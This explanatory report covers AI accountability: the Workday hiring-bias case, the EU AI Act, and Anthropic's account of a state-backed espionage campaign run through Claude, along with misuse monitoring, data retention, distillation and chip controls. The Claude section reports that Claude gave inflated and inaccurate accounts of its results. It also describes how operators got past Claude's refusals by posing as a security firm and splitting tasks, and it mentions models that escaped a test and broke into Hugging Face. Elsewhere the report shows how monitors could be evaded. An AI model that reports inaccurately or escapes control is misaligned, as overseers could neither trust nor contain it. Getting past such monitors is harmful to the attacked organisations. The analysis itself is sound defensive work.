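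In June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. She rejected this and held that a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in any discrimination, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The claims can cover applicants outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

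Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. Companies have good reason to want a lawyer's confidential advice on such tests, but if the results stay secret, applicants and employers cannot use them to check Workday's claim.

### What 60 and 100 out of 200 show

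US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 for checking whether a selection procedure disadvantages a racial group or one sex. The user divides the group's pass rate by the highest pass rate of any group. A result below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a screening program passes 60 of 200 applicants from racial group A and 100 of 200 from racial group B. The pass rates are 30% and 50%, and their ratio is 30 / 50 = 0.6, well below the guideline of 0.8. Group A would have needed 80 passes to reach it. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if every applicant had the same 40% chance of passing, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 trials.

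The ratio does not show what caused the gap. In this breakdown of the same 400 people, the program treats the two groups identically within each job:

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Pass rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 30 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 60% |
| Analyst job | 30 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 30% and 50% |

Most of group A applied for the job that was harder to get, so the ratio is 1.0 for each job but 0.6 for the two together. Pooling can also hide a problem if a program is unfair to a group in one job but favours it in another. An investigator therefore has to compare people who applied for similar work and, preferably, have similar qualifications.

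Even a gap that remains after this comparison does not decide a case. An employer can defend a test with a racial impact by showing that the job requires what it measures, and the applicants can answer that a less harmful test would have worked as well. The guideline does not apply to age claims, though courts accept other statistics for those. It also means little when the groups are small. If 6 of 20 people pass in one group and 10 of 20 in the other, the ratio is again 0.6, but luck alone would produce such a gap about one time in four.

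With very large numbers, even a small gap can be statistically significant. In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their expert found that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15. These figures rule out luck, but they do not measure the size of the gap. If about half of all applicants pass and each group has 2,000 members, 18 standard deviations is a gap of 28 percentage points. With a million in each group it is 1.3 points, which would easily satisfy the four-fifths guideline. A small gap across a million people can still deprive thousands of them of a chance at a job, but it is easier to explain by differences in where people apply.

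### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the new classes and to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject. Workday says a court would therefore have to look at each job separately to find out whether the company had acted as the employer's agent.

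Workday's defence is serious. In Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday says that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. The applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants describe rejection or silence from both groups, which is how most job applications end anyway, so a rejection alone does not show that the software contributed to it. Workday adds that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on what caused the gaps and did not study age, because his data did not include it.

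However, Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features and, if a customer consents, which score an applicant received. Some of the evidence that Workday calls missing is therefore on its own servers. Its website also advertised that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which is hard to reconcile with a tool that leaves every decision to the employer. The advertising describes what Workday was offering, though it doesn't prove how customers used the product.

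A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Customers can ignore the software's labels, but a recruiter with 800 applications who opens only the "strong" ones never sees the others and can't notice if one was mislabeled. An oncologist using Watson had the patient's file open when it recommended the wrong drug, and so had a chance to notice the mistake.

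Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members can still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), but few people would pay for a lawsuit and experts over one rejected application. Private lawsuits matter more now than when the case began. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, and the EEOC has deleted the AI guidance it cited in support of Mobley, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted.

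### Why the customer often cannot check

If Workday's defence succeeds, responsibility falls mainly on the employers. Cobbe and Singh (2021), writing about European law in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, argue that the provider of such a service is often jointly responsible with the customer under data protection law. The customer usually looks like the responsible party because it decides to use the service and for what. But leaving responsibility mainly with the customer is uncomfortable, because the provider designs the model, decides how it processes the data and largely dictates the contract.

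Like other renters, an employer that wants to check a hiring service cannot look inside the model. It can count how its own applicants fare, but if it receives only 20 applications from each group, a ratio of 0.6 may be luck, as with the 6 and the 10 above. Only the provider has enough applicants, across all its customers, to tell. Workday's contracts bar Workday from looking at applicants' confidential data, except under court order. That rule protects applicants' privacy, but it also means Workday needs permission before it can check the data for bias.

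### Contracts, agency law and the EU's division of duties

A contract between the provider and the employer can settle which of them pays for a discrimination claim. The provider may promise to cover the employer's losses. When the provider writes the terms, it more often caps what it owes and makes the employer responsible for obeying the law. Applicants never signed the contract, so it cannot take away their right to sue, but it can leave the employer paying for a fault it had no way to find.

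Under agency law, responsibility depends on who did the work, whatever the contract says. This test works for a company that sells hiring software, but it would be harder to apply to the case at the start of this report, in which an employer tells a general model to score applicants from one to ten. The model does more than a spreadsheet does because the employer has left the criteria to it, but its developer never offered to screen anybody. Resolving a claim under agency law is also slow, and no jury has heard Mobley's case nearly four years after he sued.

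The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties before anyone is harmed. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and divides these duties roughly as follows.

| | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examines the training data for bias | Makes sure the data it enters is relevant and representative, where it controls that data |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee and overrule it | Gives that job to people with the training and authority to do it |
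| Information | Supplies instructions, including accuracy and known risks | Follows the instructions and tells applicants that it uses the system |
| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Corrects them and reports serious incidents | Stops using a system that appears dangerous and informs the provider |

This is a sensible answer to the problem Cobbe and Singh describe, because each duty goes to the party that can carry it out. A rejected applicant can also ask the employer to explain what part the system played, and the employer will need the provider's instructions to give a useful answer.

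The division works less well for general models, leaving aside the EU's separate powers over their developers. A customer that puts a general model to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system, so the employer with the one-sentence instruction would have to examine training data it has never seen. The model's developer normally has to help by providing information, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and one line in an acceptable use policy might be enough to do that.

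None of the duties in the table above applies to hiring software yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect in July. Lin may well decide whether Workday faces a nationwide class before European employers have to comply.

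California took a narrower approach in September 2026, with a law against dismissals decided by AI alone. The law covers people who already have a job, so it would not have helped Mobley get one. Its advantage is that employers can comply without understanding the model, as long as a person makes the decision. How much this protects workers depends on how carefully that person reviews each case. A manager who approves 200 recommended dismissals in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, which is not long enough to read a personnel file.

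## Watching customers for misuse: the espionage campaign run through Claude

Workday knows roughly what its customers do with its screening tools, because the tools do only one job. Claude does many jobs, and someone breaking into a computer network asks it for much the same help as an engineer testing that network for weaknesses. Anthropic has to tell them apart largely by their requests. In November 2025 it described a case in which it realised a customer was an attacker only after the customer had broken into several organisations.

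### The campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that used Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

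The operators chose the targets and built software that handed out work to many copies of Claude at once. The copies searched a target's systems for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and other credentials, used those to move further into the network, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude also kept written records so another team could take over. Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use. A person approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign.

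Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the operators got around this by deceiving it. They pretended to work for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked ordinary. A real security firm would send many of the same requests, and Claude could not check whether the operators worked for one.

The group kept going long enough for Anthropic's monitoring to detect it. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and passed information to the authorities. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts the group used or how long it had operated before anyone noticed.

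A ban stops a customer from using Claude, but it doesn't remove intruders from systems they have already entered. In one example from the report, Claude created a hidden user account in a victim's database so that the intruders could come back. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. Only the victims could shut the intruders out, so the warnings probably helped them more than the bans did.

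### What nobody outside could check

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. The figure depends a good deal on what one counts. In the report's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of the time was therefore about 1% to 14%, but it included the decision to attack.

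In the first version of the summary, Anthropic also wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which lowers the peak rate by a factor of hundreds. No human hacker could type that fast, but many honest customers' programs probably can send requests at that rate, so the corrected speed is much weaker evidence of anything unusual.

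Some security researchers were sceptical of the whole account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that let organisations search their own networks for the same intruders). Without these, outsiders could not test the claim about China either. Critics also pointed out that the tools were well known and that most of the attempts had failed.

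The complaint about missing evidence still stands for this campaign. But doubts about whether models can do such work have become less convincing since July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* mentions the incident, which doesn't confirm what GTG-1002 did.

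Anthropic has an interest in the story, since it sells Claude to defenders and recommends in the report using AI for defence. But it also admits that spies used Claude for some time before it noticed, and that Claude was unreliable. Claude exaggerated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's investigators presumably did too, because a log in which Claude reports a successful break-in does not prove that one took place. The investigators could see only the group's exchanges with Claude, not its use of other models.

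### The layers of monitoring

Testing a model before release might not have revealed what GTG-1002 could do with it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the group's software as an example of how people can add abilities to a model by building a system around it. They argue that developers cannot predict all such uses and should keep watching for them after release.

The fastest safeguard is a classifier that checks each request and answer separately. It works well when a single message reveals a harmful purpose. It is much weaker when a customer splits a harmful task across many requests, as GTG-1002 did, because a request to list the services running on a server is harmless in most contexts.

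Other software therefore compares requests over time and across accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will succeed. Each variation looks like a single failed attempt, but together they leave little doubt about the user's intent. Comparison also helps detect a stolen customer key, because each request may look normal even when the account's overall pattern of use has changed. The misuse indicators that Javadi and colleagues proposed for picture services in 2020 worked on the same principle.

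According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, rules and thresholds trigger automatic action, human reviewers handle a queue of unclear cases, and staff regularly audit whether the classifiers label content correctly. A separate Threat Intelligence team investigates the most serious cases. The team used Claude to work through the enormous quantity of data from the GTG-1002 investigation.

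A banned customer can go to another provider. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) adds that someone can use several models at once, so that no single provider sees enough to become suspicious. Anthropic shares findings with authorities and other companies in serious cases, but it decides for itself when to do so. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests a central system for reporting misuse and considers two American laws as templates.

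One law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to search for them. De Mello Barreto warns that a similar law for AI might encourage companies not to look, the same temptation to "play dumb" that Javadi and colleagues saw in European law. The other law avoids this problem by requiring banks to keep records of customers and transactions. But a conversation with an AI system can reveal far more about a person than a bank transfer does, so American courts might demand stronger privacy protections. His suggestions include scanning only for a few catastrophic uses, such as making biological weapons, and deleting the records after a set time.

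### How much misuse Anthropic finds

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, about 560 accounts, used AI to make attack tools such as malware. These figures include only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and each account counts equally, whether the user was a teenager trying to write a virus or a government agency.

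Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It claims that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of that way of working. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise.

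Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and cautions that they are not typical, so they are better evidence of how bad misuse can get than of how common it is. It found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

Monitoring that relies on human review can be too slow to stop an attack. In one of the criminal cases, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a reviewer who opened the case the next morning would have been too late to prevent the theft.

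### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

Suppose that customers have 10 million conversations with a model in one day and that ten of these are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. That sounds excellent, but it will flag about 10 malicious conversations and 10,000 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is malicious is

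P = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Here r is the share of conversations that are malicious (one in a million), s is the share of malicious conversations that the classifier catches (0.99), and f is the share of innocent conversations that it flags (0.001). P is about 0.1%, so reviewers would read roughly 1,000 innocent conversations for every malicious one.

Reviewers who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 830 hours to read one day's flags, which is a day's work for more than 100 people. They would also read the private conversations of thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. Catching more of the malicious conversations would hardly help, because the classifier already catches nearly all of them. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

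Letting the software ban people without a review would be worse. If the conversations came from 100,000 accounts with 100 conversations each, the software would flag about 9,500 honest accounts at least once that day. A provider that banned accounts on the first flag would lose nearly a tenth of its customers.

A provider can greatly reduce the number of flagged conversations before a person reviews them. It could run a slower, more careful model over them, and if that model cleared 99% of the innocent ones, about 100 would remain. Counting flags by account can leave even less to review. If all ten malicious conversations came from one account, that account would almost certainly have nine or ten flags, while only about 15 honest accounts would have three or more by chance. Reviewers could then examine only the accounts with at least three flags, about 16 in all, including the attacker's.

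In practice, false alarms do not fall at random like this. A firm that tests network security would set off a cyber classifier all day and stay on the list until somebody cleared the firm. An attacker could also hide among the 9,500 by opening ten accounts and using each for a single malicious conversation.

A provider that only counts flags can delete the conversations themselves. But a count misses tasks that the classifier never flags, and GTG-1002 designed each of its tasks to look legitimate on its own. Software probably has to compare the content of many requests to find a campaign like that, which means someone has to store the content.

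### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that requests to its strongest models and the models' answers be kept for 30 days. The rule covered Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards that is on general sale. It applied on every cloud platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode companies' existing zero data retention agreements, with no way to opt out. A company that wanted to keep zero retention had to use Anthropic's other models.

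By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations. If the automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each review. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. The company also promised not to train its models on the data.

In a report that Business Standard quotes, Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

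Many of the customers who objected accepted the security argument. They objected because strict rules govern who may see the records they hold, such as a law firm's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that these companies would have had to tell their own customers that Anthropic now held their data, and rework their contracts. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

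Given how GTG-1002 worked, Anthropic has a strong case for keeping data for some time, but its case for 30 days is less clear. Help Net Security noted that the company wrote only of "a meaningful period of time" and never argued for 30 days specifically. An intruder who waited five weeks between steps would never have two of them in the same 30-day window, though few criminals are likely to wait that long.

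### Letting the customer hold the data

On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company had designed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, and an early version came out on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage and encrypt it with their own keys.

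Anthropic's monitoring software, which the cloud service runs, periodically scans stored conversations for signs of a serious attack, stolen credentials or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer, who decides what to do, and Anthropic, which cannot open the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the case file the software creates contains no requests or answers, and that the cloud company's staff cannot read the conversations either. When customers rent Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or from Google, that cloud company does the scanning and the data stays with it.

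For a bank whose key has been stolen, this is probably better than review by Anthropic. The bank can phone the employee whose account sent the requests and ask whether she was running a test, whereas Anthropic would have to guess from the text. But the bank also has to read the false alarms. At the rate in the example above, a bank with a million conversations a month would receive about 1,000 of them. Anthropic has not published the real rate.

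The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the attacker. GTG-1002 would have received the alerts about its own campaign and could have used them to learn which activities to disguise. Anthropic would also have received a warning, but its investigators could not have read the requests, and reading them was how they traced the operation in 2025. Attacks that involve several customers may also be harder to connect, since each customer's conversations are stored separately under separate keys.

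Anthropic also made an exception while it was building the system. From September, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the classifiers for individual requests still ran and that the company could withdraw the exception. But Anthropic had argued that checking requests individually was not enough for models this capable, and it had warned about thieves using large companies' credentials. It accepted that risk for several months to keep these customers' business.

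### OpenAI's zero retention

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible customers, even for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's data-logging requirement, which was still in force.

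OpenAI also agreed that some serious misuse shows only across several conversations. To find it, the company built Private Safety Processing, which it began to introduce in September. Customers keep the conversations on their own systems, or will be able to store them with OpenAI, encrypted with keys they hold. OpenAI's software compares related conversations and sends the customer the full alert, but sends OpenAI only the type of problem and its severity.

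"Zero retention" therefore means that OpenAI keeps no readable copy, but there is still a copy that its software can examine. The Stack noticed the similarity to Anthropic's new system, which also needs stored conversations that software can scan. The two companies now have much the same design, although they started from opposite positions.

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, so that staff can review them, because American law requires the company to report such material.

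The most important gap, noted by The Indian Express, is that OpenAI had not explained how it would deal with false alarms. In the example with 10 million conversations, OpenAI would receive about 10,010 signals, each with a category and a severity but nothing to show whether it was one of the ten real ones. OpenAI could look for customers with many signals, but to settle a particular case it would need the customer to share the conversation. An honest customer whose account was at risk would have a good reason to share it, but a dishonest one could refuse or send only part of it. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to suspend the account without having seen the full conversation.

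### Private inference

Even with zero retention, OpenAI's servers normally handle a readable version of each request while the model processes it. A dishonest administrator or an intruder could in principle copy that version. In late November 2026, OpenAI began testing private inference with a few customers. The service is meant to hide requests and answers from the company during processing too.

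*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that the service uses confidential computing. It runs the calculations in an isolated part of the hardware, where verifiable controls restrict access. Apple protects some Siri requests in a similar way. In confidential computing, the hardware usually first proves to the customer's software which program it is running. The customer's software then sends an encrypted request that only the isolated part can open, and the answer comes back encrypted.

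The customer still has to trust the maker of the hardware and whoever checked the program. It is also too early to judge OpenAI's version. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details, the price or a launch date.

Private inference can still include safety checks. A classifier can run inside the isolated hardware, next to the model, and block a request without any person seeing it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such techniques can serve both safety and privacy. That is plausible for dangers OpenAI has anticipated but less convincing for new ones, because people usually have to read some examples before they can write a rule or train a classifier. When OpenAI first rented out GPT-3, it expected disinformation but found sellers of dubious medical products by looking at what customers did.

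The table compares the arrangements. The entries for private inference are partly an interpretation, since OpenAI has published so little about it.

| Arrangement | What automated checks can examine | What the provider's staff can see | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention without stored conversations | One request or conversation at a time | No conversations | Finding attacks spread over many conversations |
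| Anthropic's 30-day rule | At least 30 days of conversations | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Customers who may not share their data |
| Anthropic's customer-held storage | Stored conversations, in periodic scans | An alert without the text | Investigating an alert by itself |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Related conversations | The type and severity of a problem | Telling real alarms from false ones by itself |
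| Private inference | Whatever the checks inside the isolated hardware cover | No text, even while the model is working | Studying kinds of misuse it did not expect |

The more private arrangements are safest with customers the provider has good reason to trust, and both companies restrict them to eligible organisations. A spy could pose as such an organisation or steal a key from one, so the provider also has to check who is using the account.

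## Finding out who the customer is: stolen keys, false accounts and rented chips

A valid key shows a provider which account a request comes from, but not who sent it or whether the account's details are true. In 2024 Microsoft found people using keys stolen from its paying customers. In 2026 Anthropic accused three AI companies of renting Claude through thousands of accounts with false details. The two cases need different remedies, because checking the account holder's identity can expose a false name but won't stop someone else from using a stolen key.

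### Stolen keys at Microsoft

Microsoft's Azure cloud rents out OpenAI's models, including DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that outsiders had got into the service, according to teiss, a security news site. That December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. By February 2025 it had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

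Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of a group the company calls Storm-2139 gathered exposed customer credentials from public sources. Some members wrote software to get around the safety filters, others sold access, and the buyers made images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the scheme produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

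The requests made with stolen keys appeared on Microsoft's servers under the names of legitimate customers. Microsoft could have checked those customers' company records, owners and bank details and found nothing wrong. Three of the people it sued had gained access but apparently had not made anything its rules forbid. A content filter would not catch such users, though the customer whose key they used might notice the bill.

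Microsoft was able to sue without a law about AI, relying mainly on laws against hacking and racketeering, along with copyright and trademark law. The court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* recounts that the court unsealed the case in January 2025. People in the group's chat channels then published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users.

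Microsoft took this reaction as a sign of "powerful deterrent impact". The lawsuit frightened some people, but the company gave no figures on whether key theft fell. There was also evidence that the group had targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so losing access to Azure would not necessarily have stopped it.

A more direct remedy is to make a stolen key less useful. A provider can search public websites for its customers' keys and cancel any it finds. It can also let customers restrict a key to their own computers or cap its daily spending, but these limits help only customers who turn them on.

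### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
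| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek is probably the best known of the three, but it accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects that these companies used false accounts to distill a competitor's model, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on use in China. Fortune (2026) touched on the harder question of what counts as standard industry practice.

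The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore had to look at many accounts together. It found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many similar requests aimed at a few abilities. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other request data, in some cases with help from industry partners, and traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

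None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. This lends Anthropic's account some support, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

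### What distillation takes from the provider

If each of the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, they would cost $880,000 in total at the invented prices used earlier for the clinic's chatbot ($5 and $25 per million tokens). Anthropic presumably earned some money from the accounts in the meantime. But developing a leading model costs far more than $880,000, and a competitor that can get even part of Claude's ability for that price can undercut Anthropic without paying for the research.

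Distillation also gets around the provider's use controls. Anthropic's account bans, classifiers and logs work only on requests that pass through its servers. Once another company has trained a model on Claude's answers, that company decides who may use that model and for what. If the company publishes the weights, no one can control how the model is used.

Anthropic adds that such a model is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible but less certain, since a model trained on Claude's answers may also learn some of its refusals. However, the company training the model chooses which answers to include and can leave the refusals out.

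Anthropic goes further and claims that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The numbers it published do not establish that. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, for example, could help teach a model a narrow skill but would be a tiny part of the data used to train a large one. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China, and the claim helps its case by offering another explanation for Chinese progress that might otherwise suggest the limits don't work.

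### Checking names, countries and owners

Most online accounts require only an email address and a means of payment. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its newest models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes false accounts more expensive, though not impossible. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network might have needed thousands of real people's documents under a rule like OpenAI's.

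After the campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that false accounts most often exploited. Providers tend to make access easy for these customers, so the tighter checks also burden honest students and small firms.

Anthropic also bans customers by country. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it does not offer Claude commercially in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks". A company could get around a ban based only on location by signing up through a foreign subsidiary. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it does not serve. It reasoned that such owners may face laws that compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

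Ownership is harder to check than an address. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the two stakes gives a Chinese share of 36%, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the German firm because it has a majority at both steps. The provider has to decide which measure to use, and it needs ownership records that many countries do not publish.

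The rule is also a crude measure of danger, because a Swedish manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner loses access even if it would use the service only for payroll.

Resellers stand between the developer and the customer. An authorised reseller, such as Amazon's cloud business, has a contract with the developer that can require it to check its customers. The services that Anthropic describes were unauthorised, and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers to make the campaigns harder to detect. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic now shares technical signs of these networks with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, which should help because the networks also use accounts on other companies' clouds.

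| Who is really using the account | What might reveal it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with an honest customer's key | A change in how the account behaves | Light use looks normal |
| Someone with invented details | An identity document or company register | The person may have borrowed a real identity |
| A subsidiary of a banned company | Ownership records | The records may be secret or out of date |
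| Customers of an unauthorised reseller | Similar activity across many accounts | Ordinary requests can hide the pattern |

### Checking who rents the processors

A company that can't rent Claude can rent processors and train a model of its own. The owner of the processors usually knows even less about the customer's work than Anthropic would.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending a banking practice to cloud companies. Banks must verify who their customers are and report certain activity to the government. Cloud companies would do the same for customers who rent enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, keeping records and reporting high-risk customers.

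The threshold would change over time so that it covered only the most advanced projects. The government would need its own experts to run the scheme. Other countries would have to adopt something similar, or customers could rent elsewhere.

Egan and Heim's main argument resembles Shevlane's case for renting out models. A government that lets a company buy chips has little control over them afterwards, but a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. Checks on rented chips can therefore be more precise than a ban on sales.

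In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the order by President Biden behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an order Trump himself had signed in 2021.

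That month, the Biden administration had also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips were renting them abroad. Since October 2023, American rules had restricted exports of these chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rules did not specify whether this included chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

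### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the rule in mid-November, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. It took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

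A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others as embargoed.

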